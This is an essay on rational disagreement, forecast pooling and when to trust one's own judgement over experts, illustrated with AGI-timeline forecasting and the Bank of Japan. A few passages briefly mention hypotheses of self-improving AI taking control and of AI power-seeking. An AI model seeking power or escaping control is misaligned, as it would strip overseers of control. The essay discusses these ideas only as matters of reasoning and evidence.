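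Without a common prior, two people can share all their information and still disagree. Philosophers and economists dispute which differences between priors are rational, so Cowen and Hanson ask whether typical disagreements are *honest*, meaning that people meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. They conclude that most are not, usually because people deceive themselves. People tend to believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey Cowen and Hanson cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a school administrator favours his own son for an award.

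Cowen and Hanson call someone *meta-rational* if she seeks only the truth, understands the theory of disagreement and doesn't hold priors that favour herself. Suppose one in ten thousand of two billion people were meta-rational, and each person had a hundred long conversations with people chosen at random. About a thousand pairs of meta-rational people would meet and stop having dishonest disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion, and infer that almost nobody is meta-rational. This isn't strong evidence, since a thousand such pairs among two billion people would be easy to miss. Their point about self-favouring priors doesn't depend on it.

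Several of the theorem's conditions fail for someone in Ruth's position. The economist who predicts AGI in 2050 has never heard of her, so their credences are not common knowledge, and he can't respond to hers. He may also have stated his opinion more boldly than he holds it. They probably have different priors too. Aumann noted that disagreement between people who respect each other might be evidence against common priors, but he thought they might instead suspect each other of systematic bias. *Rational Disagreement*, a working paper in economics, models people who correctly predict the overall distribution of results but still disagree about which individuals do better. Ruth and the economist might likewise agree on how often forecasters are right but disagree about which of them is the better forecaster.

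Hanson has since adopted a position between deferring to everyone and trusting oneself. In *On Disagreement, Again*, he says that a person with about as much expertise as others may reject their consensus only if she can identify a particularly strong way in which the topic impairs most people's thinking. He often denies snoring when his wife tells him about it at night, for example, and she can safely disagree because he is half asleep. He warns against simply assuming that everyone who disagrees with you has an impairment you haven't yet identified.

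So the theorem doesn't require Ruth to agree with the economist, but it does make ignoring him hard to justify, because he may still know something she doesn't. She has to estimate how much his opinion is worth as evidence, without the exchange that would have led them to agree.

### Combining evidence and averaging opinions

Suppose two people each tell Ruth that they have a credence of 0.8 in some claim, and all three began with an even prior, a credence of 0.5. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. Since the prior odds were 1 to 1, each person's evidence must have had a Bayes factor of 4. If they had separate evidence, Ruth should multiply the factors:

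1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the credence is 16/17, or about 0.94

If they both read the same report and drew the same conclusion from it, Ruth should count the factor of 4 only once, and her credence should be 0.8. If they shared only some of their evidence, the answer usually lies between these figures. Ruth often won't know how much they shared, and Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) includes this among the common obstacles to forming accurate beliefs.

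The prior also matters. If everyone had started at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, and two people with separate evidence had both arrived at 0.5, each person's evidence would again have multiplied the odds by 4. Their combined evidence would justify odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8, even though neither person thinks the claim is more likely than not.

People who combine forecasts rarely know the prior or the overlap, so they usually pool the credences by a simple rule. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. *Log-odds pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, which for two people means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. For credences of 0.1 and 0.01, linear pooling gives 0.055. The corresponding odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so log-odds pooling gives odds of 1 to the square root of 891, or about 1 to 29.8, which is a credence of about 0.032.

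| The two credences | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling | Separate evidence, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

The two rules give similar results for moderate credences but can differ a lot near 0 or 1. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the pair in the last row and argues that 3.2 percent is a bad answer and 5.5 percent a better one. The higher figure is correct if Ruth thinks one of the two experts has the right probability but has no idea which, because her credence is then half of 0.1 plus half of 0.01. The choice can affect what she does, since a precaution that costs 4 percent of the loss it would prevent is worth paying for at 5.5 percent but not at 3.2 percent.

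Log-odds pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether Ruth combines the experts' credences before or after a Bayesian update. Suppose both experts see new evidence with a Bayes factor of 9. Their credences rise to 0.5 and about 0.083. Ruth gets 0.29 if she takes the linear average of these, but 0.34 if she averages first and then updates from 0.055. With log-odds pooling she gets 0.23 in either order.

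Neither rule gives 0.94 for two people at 0.8, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always sub-optimal, because it doesn't behave as though it had collected the forecasters' information. *Support for geometric pooling* reports a related result that, when people share a prior, linear pooling with positive weights can't in general reproduce the Bayesian response to their opinions.

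The usual remedy is *extremizing*, which means moving the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains that this often improves forecasts because the forecasters are using different parts of the available information. One method is to raise the pooled odds to a power. For two people at 0.8, a power of 1 leaves the credence at 0.8, 1.5 gives 0.89, and 2 gives 0.94. A power of 1 is right if they had the same evidence, and a power of 2 if their evidence was entirely separate. Extremizing doesn't help the two people who moved from 0.2 to 0.5, because their average is equally far from 0 and 1.

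Ruth therefore can't choose the right amount of extremizing until she knows how much evidence the forecasters shared. That may be one reason simple methods do well in practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes an earlier finding that simple averages seem to work as well as or better than more elaborate methods, but also notes that linear pools are not extreme enough on average.

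### How many independent opinions are there?

People can share mistakes as well as evidence, which limits how much averaging their opinions helps. Suppose several people guess the price a house will fetch. Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* points out that if their guesses are scattered around the true price, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The average of 10 guesses is about three times as accurate as a typical guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. This holds only if their errors are independent.

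Suppose instead that n people have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. Let v be the variance of one person's error, that is, its average square. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

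v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent opinions would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 opinions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Number of opinions | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

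However large the group, it is never worth more than 1/r independent opinions. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the variance of each valuer's error came from a price index that they all use and the other half from personal misjudgements. In a large group the misjudgements cancel out, but the error from the index remains. Asking 80 more valuers who use that index would barely improve the estimate, and Ruth would do better to find one who doesn't.

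### How much weight should your own estimate get?

If Ruth has made her own estimate of the price, she can combine it with the panel's average. Let a be the typical size of her error, b the typical size of the error in the panel's average, and r the correlation between the two errors. If she gives her own estimate a weight of w and the panel's 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

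This is smallest when:

w = (b² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

Suppose Ruth's typical error is twice the panel's, so that a = 2 and b = 1. If the errors are independent, w = 1/(4 + 1), or 1/5. If she values the house at $500,000 and the panel values it at $400,000, her best estimate is then $420,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1 = 0, and she should give her own estimate no weight. At higher correlations the weight is negative, which puts the best estimate below the panel's $400,000. She would have to know the correlation very accurately to use a negative weight, so it is safer to treat it as zero.

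When a and b are equal, the weight is 1/2 for any correlation below 1, which agrees with the equal weight view.

The formula assumes that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that they don't tend to be too high or too low, and that Ruth knows how large the errors are. If every member of the panel overvalues houses by $50,000 because they all use last year's prices, a weight of 4/5 on their average carries $40,000 of that error into the combined estimate. People also seem to be poor judges of their own typical error, as the professors who rated themselves above average illustrate. Suppose Ruth's errors are twice the panel's and independent of them, but she thinks they are the same size. She then gives herself a weight of 1/2, and the combined estimate has a typical error 12% larger than the panel's, so she would have done better to copy the panel. With the correct weight of 1/5, the typical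 error would have been 11% smaller than the panel's. Overrating herself therefore adds slightly more error than the correct weight would have removed.

Lewis argues that your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's. The formula gives the same result when everyone is equally accurate and everyone's errors are equally correlated. Suppose Ruth is as accurate as each of 20 valuers, and the errors of any two of the 21 have a correlation of 0.5. Her weight should be 1/21. The 20 valuers are worth only 1.9 independent opinions, but this doesn't increase Ruth's weight, because her errors overlap with theirs as much as theirs overlap with each other's. If her errors were independent of theirs, her weight would be about 0.34. To justify that weight, she would need evidence that she had reached her estimate by a different route, and disagreeing with the panel isn't enough to show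 that.

The blog post *Epistemic modesty* raises a puzzle. If one equally reliable person who disagrees with you can lower your credence from 80 to 50 percent, the opinions of billions of people should apparently make it irrational for anyone to reject a consensus. But if those people share many of their errors, their average may be little more accurate than the opinion of one or two of them. Ruth should then be less certain that the consensus is right, though this alone doesn't give her a reason to prefer her own opinion.

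Averaging estimates is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which two people at 0.8 justified 0.94. If ten independent valuers put the price at $420,000 on average, Ruth's best estimate is still $420,000, but she can be much more confident that the house will sell for over $400,000 than after hearing one valuer.

### Two researchers against one

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a talk to students, Buck Shlegeris (2020) described how he had chosen between two employers. They were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worked on making advanced AI safe, and Paul Christiano, a researcher with a different approach. Christiano told Shlegeris that his work would be four times worse at MIRI. Shlegeris thought all three men were much smarter than he was, and since two of them favoured MIRI's approach, he counted the score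 as "two to one". He added that he didn't think the story made him sound very virtuous. He also chose MIRI because it wanted people with his programming skills, while Christiano needed someone who was good at machine learning.

How far he should have moved depends on how many of the three opinions were independent. Suppose he began with an even prior and thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano each had a 60 percent chance of being right about which approach was better. If all three had judged independently, two opinions for MIRI and one against would justify a credence of 0.6 that MIRI's approach was better. If Soares would have agreed with Yudkowsky whatever the truth was, the two of them counted as one opinion, which Christiano's cancelled, and the credence should have stayed at 0.5. By the formula for shared errors, the two MIRI researchers would together count as about 1.3 independent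 opinions if their correlation were 0.5, and about 1.1 if it were 0.8.

The true correlation is unknown, but there are reasons to think it was high. Soares ran the institute, and he and Yudkowsky worked on the same research programme. People also tend to join an institute because they already believe in its approach, so agreement among its staff is weak evidence that the approach is right. The same would apply to any of Christiano's colleagues whom Shlegeris might have counted on the other side. By the time of the talk, Shlegeris had moved towards Christiano's view in many ways, but he stayed at MIRI because his skills were more useful there.

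## When may one person trust their own judgement over expert opinion?

Lewis defends a strong form of epistemic modesty. He holds that, on almost every question, the balance of opinion among your peers and superiors should almost entirely determine your credence, and that your own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's. Shlegeris came close to following this advice when he counted the opinions of three researchers he thought cleverer than himself.

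Hardly anyone rejects modesty altogether. If you think the bins are collected on Thursday, but all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you should start to doubt your belief. Lewis applies the same reasoning to the minimum wage, free will and the existence of God, even for people who have studied those questions for months. His working rule is to find the plausible experts on a question and believe whatever they agree on. If they disagree, you should have little confidence in any answer, including the one you find most convincing.

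### Lewis's case for modesty

Lewis imagines two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one that may be an oak. Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, a bystander, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 0.6. If Adam and Beatrice disagreed about 10,000 trees, Oliver's estimates would have smaller errors on average than either of theirs. Adam knows everything that Oliver knows, so he should do at least as well.

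Lewis argues that Adam should give the leaves he examined no further weight, because his 0.8 already takes them into account. If Adam moved to 0.6 and then went back up because the leaves looked convincing, he would be counting them twice. Lewis admits in a note that splitting the difference is only approximately right, but Adam and Beatrice have no separate evidence left to combine.

Lewis argues that an amateur should give an expert's judgement more than equal weight. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, reading the sundial adds practically nothing. The comparison assumes that experts are extremely accurate, which is a safer assumption when they estimate the boiling point of a metal than when they predict the date of a future invention.

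Lewis also appeals to the record of people who defy expert opinion. Even those with a reputation for doing it well seem to him like venture capitalists, who succeed more often than chance but still fail most of the time. Suppose a woman has rejected the consensus on 20 questions and was right about 5 of them, when a random dissenter would have been right about one. Her record is remarkable enough that experts should re-examine any consensus she rejects, but she should still expect to be wrong on the next question, with a probability of about 0.75. An investor can profit at those odds because one success can pay for many failures, but one important true belief doesn't make a person's other beliefs more accurate. Lewis gives only his impression of these people, not a count of their successes and failures, so this part of his case is weaker than the argument about Oliver.

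### Objections from people who think they know better

When an argument seems to settle a question but experts who know it remain unconvinced, they probably know something else that a beginner doesn't. For example, introductory economics courses teach that a minimum wage hurts the workers it is meant to help, because employers will dismiss anyone whose labour is worth less than the minimum. Yet Lewis cites a poll in which 38 American economists, all of whom know this argument, split fairly evenly on whether the minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers.

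New evidence is a better reason to disagree, because the experts haven't considered it. Lewis says you should then forecast what they would think after seeing it. You can check that forecast by showing them the evidence. He passes on a suggestion that a dissenter and a sceptic hire an expert to read the dissenter's work. If the expert changes their mind, the sceptic pays the fee; if not, the dissenter does.

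Lewis asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" If ideology distorts professional economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. Even someone who shows that one group of experts is worthless may know less about the subject than another group does.

Lewis finds it harder to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that anyone could make a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. You had to know some physics to see that the physicists were the people to ask. Lewis suggests using your own judgement to work out which smaller questions the answer depends on, then deferring to the right experts on each. For example, astronomers who thought space travel was impossible agreed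 with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft needed. They were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, which astronomers were not especially qualified to judge. Lewis concedes that this procedure begins to look like the independent reasoning that modesty was supposed to replace.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

Yudkowsky (2017) sees judging who is likely to be right as the main task. *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, treats an institution's reliability as something to investigate like anything else. It starts from a joke about an economist who won't believe there is a $20 bill on the pavement because somebody would already have picked it up. On a quiet street, the economist is being silly. But a bill that has apparently lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down, because so many people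 have had the chance and motive to take it.

Yudkowsky trusts the market's short-term prices for large companies' shares over any opinion of his own. Investment firms pay physicists to look for pricing errors, and the trades that profit from an error also correct it. A central bank is different because a single committee controls the money supply, and its members earn no bonus when the economy grows. Outsiders who notice a mistake can't correct it, and they can't profit from it either, because investors have already allowed for its effects. The mistake can last for years even if many people know about it.

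Poor incentives remove one reason to assume that a central bank is right, but they don't show that it is wrong. Yudkowsky accepts this and says he would not have been very surprised to find the Bank of Japan either competent or incompetent. To conclude that it had made a particular mistake, he needed some knowledge of monetary policy or a reliable way to choose between economists.

Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can apply modesty consistently. Most people believe in God, so a modest atheist should apparently move a long way towards their view. If the atheist replies that scientists are better judges than the public, a believer can reply that priests are better judges than scientists. Each has used their own judgement to decide whose opinion counts.

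Lewis does the same when he puts his credence in God at 0.1. He discounts the large number of believers because they didn't form their beliefs independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible, but a religious reader could make different ones. Lewis can reply that it is often easier to tell who is reliable than to answer the question yourself. A patient may be able to compare two surgeons' death rates without knowing how to operate, but it is less clear that anyone can rank philosophers of religion without forming an opinion about religion.

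Yudkowsky also argues that your confidence in your own reasoning isn't worthless just because cranks are equally confident in theirs. Dreamers usually believe they are awake, so if that belief were your only evidence, you would have to allow about a one in three chance that you are dreaming now. You can be more confident than that because you have other evidence, even though a dreamer couldn't use it. Similarly, a person who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them needn't rate herself as if she hadn't. But she needs evidence that the practice made her more accurate, because a crank may have studied just as hard.

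Yudkowsky describes getting such evidence, and it went against him. He and a colleague, Anna Salamon, disagreed about how to teach people to abandon failing projects. He wanted to write a careful lesson, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise one. She understood his reasons and still disagreed. Anyone going by reputation would have backed him, and he too decided that he was more likely to be right, but he spent about two months on a script that failed. He concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was reasoning well, and he became reluctant to disagree with her.

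### How well has the Bank of Japan example stood up?

Yudkowsky's main example concerns monetary policy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report about AI that improves itself, he needed to estimate how fast a fully developed economy grows. He declined to base the estimate on Japan because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this, since Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavily regulated markets. John had reason to doubt him, because Yudkowsky had previously endorsed a theory of obesity that he now regards as badly wrong, and had lost money to John by betting that AI would improve more slowly on certain measures than it did.

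Yudkowsky relied on economics bloggers, particularly Scott Sumner, because he had seen some of them make correct predictions and their reasoning seemed sound as far as he could follow it. Less than a month after the exchange with John, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda. Yudkowsky writes that inflation-adjusted output had been falling and then grew by 2.3 percent. He took this as confirmation that the old policy had cost Japan trillions of dollars.

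Yudkowsky was less of an outsider than the story suggests. According to *Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap*, the economist Adam Posen called for a 3 percent inflation target in 1998, and Paul Krugman suggested 4 percent the same year, though partly to stimulate research. While writing the chapter, Yudkowsky found that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank. Since experts disagreed, Lewis's rule would have allowed him little confidence in either side, but it wouldn't have required him to trust the Bank.

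The economic figures are a bigger problem. Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked them against official data and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop during the global recession. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, but he could see no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. There was also no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, which Barnett attributes to a rise in sales tax. He objects to Yudkowsky presenting the results as a clear success when they were not, but has no strong disagreement with Sumner about monetary policy.

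The Bank of Japan published its own review of the policy in December 2024. investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024) reports that the policy raised GDP by an estimated 1.3 to 1.8 percent. Japan's economy produces very roughly $5 trillion a year, so if output was higher by that proportion every year, the annual gain was about $65 billion to $90 billion. At that rate, it would take more than a decade to gain $1 trillion. The Bank was assessing its own work, so the estimate may be generous, but it also concluded that the policy had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2 percent (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024, *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*).

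Kazuo Ueda, Kuroda's successor, gave a similar account in his speech *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (2024). He said that the policy had stimulated the economy and, along with government spending and a recovery abroad, had helped to end deflation in the mid-2010s. Inflation then stayed below 2 percent, he said, because more women and older people took jobs, which held wages down, and because firms and customers were slow to stop assuming that prices would stay the same.

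In October 2026 the Bank announced that underlying inflation had roughly reached the target after nearly 14 years, according to The Straits Times' *Bank of Japan declares victory in hitting price target, signals near-term hikes*. But Ueda had said in his 2024 speech that firms changed their behaviour when import prices rose sharply after the pandemic began, while workers were already becoming scarce. The announcement therefore doesn't show that the 2013 policy eventually worked as planned.

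Yudkowsky was therefore probably right that Japan would benefit from easier money, but the evidence doesn't support the size of the benefit he claimed. One could argue in his defence that the Bank still created too little money, as the low inflation suggests, but then nobody tested the policy he wanted, and he can't count the episode as a success either.

His argument about incentives doesn't depend on the Japan example, but the example does weaken his claim that a careful non-specialist can tell which experts are right without much self-doubt. He could easily check his opinion by looking up Japan's output before and after 2013, and he got the figures wrong. He also admits that he cherry-picked the example. As he notes, governments mostly try policies that already have respectable supporters, so a dissenter's least conventional ideas rarely get tested.

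### Refuting a view and establishing its rival

Yudkowsky may have been right that the Bank was mistaken but wrong about what the mistake had cost. Shlegeris (2019), in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*, found the same pattern in many of his own past opinions on subjects where he had thought the usual view stupid. He still thought most of the arguments he had rejected were bad, but he had come to think his own views were confused and often wrong.

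In the early 2010s, for example, he thought that people dismissed the dangers of advanced AI for poor reasons. He believed that someone would eventually build a single AI that improved itself and took control, so researchers had to give it good values and an off switch. He now considers this much too simple. He had ignored the possibility that AI might advance more gradually, or become powerful without improving itself. He was right to expect a problem but far too confident about its form.

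Shlegeris's opinions about bicycle theft went wrong in a different way. People gave him bad arguments for calling the police on bicycle thieves, so he rejected the conclusion. Later he decided that tolerating theft does a lot of harm, partly because everyone then has to buy locks. The people he had argued with were largely right but couldn't explain why. He suspects that this is common, because people learn things from experience and then give poor reasons for them when asked.

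Even if you refute a view completely, you may have given only modest support to the alternative you prefer. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that the Bank of Japan's old policy was about right, 0.1 that it cost trillions, and 0.3 that it was a smaller mistake. She then finds proof that the policy was wrong, though the proof doesn't show how wrong. Her remaining credences add up to 0.4, so she divides each by that total:

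0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 that it cost trillions

0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 that it was a smaller mistake

She has won her argument with the Bank, but the claim that it lost trillions is still probably false. In practice, she may also have missed some possibilities, which is a reason to lower her credence in that claim further.

One reader of Shlegeris's essay described a similar experience at a casino. The reader could see other poker players' mistakes and expected to win their money, but playing well for a whole evening is harder than noticing someone else's bad bet, and the reader couldn't win until after a full week of training and practice.

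Shlegeris now tries to leave the details open. He thinks he should have said that something like his story about AI would probably happen, and that one step could happen in any of four ways or in a way he hadn't thought of. Ruth could be equally cautious. An economist might expect AGI in 2050 because he thinks electricity will run short. If Ruth finds a flaw in his calculation, she has one less reason to expect a delay, but AGI might still arrive late because training methods stop improving or because of an obstacle neither of them has considered.

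### What a group loses when everyone defers

Deferring to others can make one person more accurate while making the group less accurate. In an example from Lewis, Adam has a credence of 0.8, Beatrice 0.4 and Charlie 0.4. If Charlie averages the three original figures, he gets about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already averaged her credence with Adam's and reports 0.6, Charlie averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6. His result is higher because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time.

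The error can become much worse in a larger group. Suppose people estimate a quantity one after another, each making one observation, with independent errors of the same typical size. If everyone reports only their own observation, the tenth person moves the group's average one tenth of the way toward her observation. If everyone instead reports the midpoint between their own observation and the average so far, she moves it only one twentieth of the way.

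Now suppose that everybody follows Lewis's rule of counting themselves as one opinion among many, and reports the result. If the average of the first n reports is A, the next person observes x and reports:

(nA + x) / (n + 1)

When the group includes this report in its average, the new average is:

A + (x − A) / (n + 1)²

The tenth person now moves the average by only one hundredth of the gap, because her observation makes up a tenth of her report, which makes up a tenth of the average. The first person's observation always keeps more than half the weight. The table shows how many independent observations the group's average is worth.

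| Number of people | Report only their own observation | Report half their own, half the average so far | Count themselves as one opinion and report the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 42 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 341 | 3.4 |

If people report their opinions in turn, and each gives their own observation the same weight as each earlier report, the average of the reports is never worth more than 3.5 independent observations, however many people there are. An outsider who saw a thousand people in close agreement might take this as strong evidence, although most of them had only repeated what the first few thought. No information would be lost if everyone knew exactly how the earlier reports were made, since they could then work out the original observations, but published opinions rarely come with those details.

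Lewis's solution is for Beatrice to keep two credences, as Ruth does. She should report her independent impression of 0.4, so that Charlie doesn't count Adam's view twice, and act on her all-things-considered view of 0.6. She may also keep looking for errors in the consensus.

Lewis finds this attitude in Sumner, the economist whose blog persuaded Yudkowsky. Sumner thinks it is important to develop his own theories and argue for them, because that helps the profession find the truth. But he says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour, because he sees no objective reason to prefer his opinion to Krugman's. Lewis concedes that few people may be able to spend their careers on an idea they think is probably wrong.

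### When is it defensible to depart from the experts?

Anyone who rejects expert opinion needs a reason to think the experts are unreliable that doesn't depend on the disputed question. The reason also has to apply to the experts more than to the dissenter, or the dissenter can't answer Lewis's question about how they are better. Someone who would lose money by being wrong might meet both conditions by pointing to poor incentives at a central bank. Pointing to political bias usually isn't enough, because amateurs have political opinions too.

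A dissenter has more reason to trust their own judgement if some experts already agree with them. Someone who sided with Krugman against the Bank of Japan knew that at least one leading economist had considered the usual objections and rejected them. A dissenter without such allies should show the evidence to people who can judge it. If none of them changes their mind, the evidence is probably weaker than the dissenter thought.

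Past disputes with experts can also justify a person's confidence in their own judgement, if they were right in more than half of them. Beating chance isn't enough, as the woman who was right about 5 questions out of 20 shows. The past disputes should be similar to the new one, and the person should have written down their opinions before anyone knew the answers, because otherwise it is too easy to remember only the successes.

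She also needs evidence for her own answer, beyond the faults she has found in the experts' answer. If the evidence shows only that the Bank created too little money, she shouldn't claim to know that this cost trillions.

A person can sometimes act against the usual advice without believing the experts are wrong. Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal depression. A small lightbox hadn't helped her, but spending the winter in sunny Chile had. He couldn't find any study of much brighter indoor lighting, so he spent about $600 on 130 light bulbs. Her symptoms mostly disappeared the first winter and partly the next, when she used fewer lights. One patient's recovery is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for others. But even with a 10% chance of success, the bulbs were worth buying if a cure was worth more than $6,000 to the couple.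 The governors of a central bank would need much better evidence before doubling the money supply, because a mistake would harm a whole country.

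## How confident can a non-technical argument make you?

Anyone who rejects expert opinion needs evidence for their own answer. Ruth's main evidence that AGI will come by 2030 is a non-technical argument. She has checked each step and found no mistake. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely she was to notice a mistake if there was one.

Mistakes are easier to notice in bookkeeping than in a non-technical argument. A bookkeeper enters every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so total debits must equal total credits. If they don't, someone has made an error, even if nobody knows where. "Debit" means the same thing on every page, and a second accountant who adds up the columns should get the same totals. Proofs, calculations and experiments have similar advantages. Their terms have fixed meanings, other people can repeat the steps, and errors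 often produce a visible sign, such as a contradiction or an unexpected reading.

Ruth's argument about AI lacks these safeguards. One of its claims is that four drivers of progress will "keep working" through 2028. Two readers could disagree, without realising it, about whether a driver is still working if it yields half as much progress per dollar as before, and no inconsistency would alert them.

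An argument can seem convincing only because nobody has thought of the right counterexample. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so they should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith shares the worry but points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process by which they build AI. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument supports it less than it first seems to.

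Words can also hide a practical difficulty. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a tax on the value of land. Since nobody can respond to the tax by producing less land, it shouldn't distort anyone's decisions. Many people find this persuasive, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth, and that may introduce inefficiency. Sempere expects such problems to be worse in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead, because the concepts may stop fitting the world.

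### Technical arguments fail too

In March 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device called Castle Bravo. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, and the fallout killed one of the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers understood the theory, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They were leading experts doing a physics calculation, and they knew how much depended on it.

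The explosion made that error obvious, but a flaw in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, went unnoticed until the collider had been running for five years. Some people had feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years and the Earth was still here. Tegmark and Bostrom then pointed out that only people whose planet has survived can ask the question, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

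Turning a verbal argument into mathematics may not strengthen its weakest part. Several researchers have proved theorems meant to support the claim that many different goals would lead AI systems to seek power. Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so someone still has to argue, usually in words, that real AI systems satisfy those assumptions.

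### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

An argument that gives a claim a 95 percent probability does so only on the condition that the argument is sound. Ord and his colleagues include the other possibility with this formula:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here X is the claim, and the vertical line means "if the argument is". Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her argument is sound. If it is unsound, she would give AGI by 2030 a probability of 30 percent. Then:

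0.95 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.665 + 0.09 = 0.755

The argument therefore supports a credence of about 75 percent. The result depends more on her fallback figure of 30 percent as the argument becomes less reliable.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 30% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 68% | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 72.5% |

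Ord and colleagues designed the formula for tiny risks. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, there may be a one in a thousand chance that the report is wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They note that a small chance of error hardly affects a moderate estimate. But the chance of error in a verbal argument about future technology is much larger than one in a thousand, so Ruth needs the correction even though her figures are moderate.

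The fallback figure is the hardest to set. It shouldn't normally be zero, because people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. Ruth can ask what she would believe about 2030 if a friend showed her a fatal flaw in the argument. She would still know how quickly AI had improved in recent years. But if people who have worked on the case for years can't produce a sound argument, that counts slightly against the conclusion.

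She also has to decide whether to include other people's forecasts in her fallback. If she does, the result is no longer her independent impression, and she mustn't count them again when she forms her all-things-considered view. Her independent impression of 0.6 would be correct if the argument had an even chance of being sound and her fallback, without anyone else's forecasts, were 0.25.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

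To estimate how often scientific papers are seriously flawed, Ord and his colleagues start with retractions. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than this, because many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

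Nobody keeps such records for arguments in words. Ruth could make a small one by finding 20 articles from ten years ago that predicted a technology on grounds she would have accepted, and counting how many were wrong. If 6 were, she could start by assuming a 30 percent chance that a similar prediction is wrong. She should choose the articles before looking up the outcomes, or she may pick the ones that make her judgement look good.

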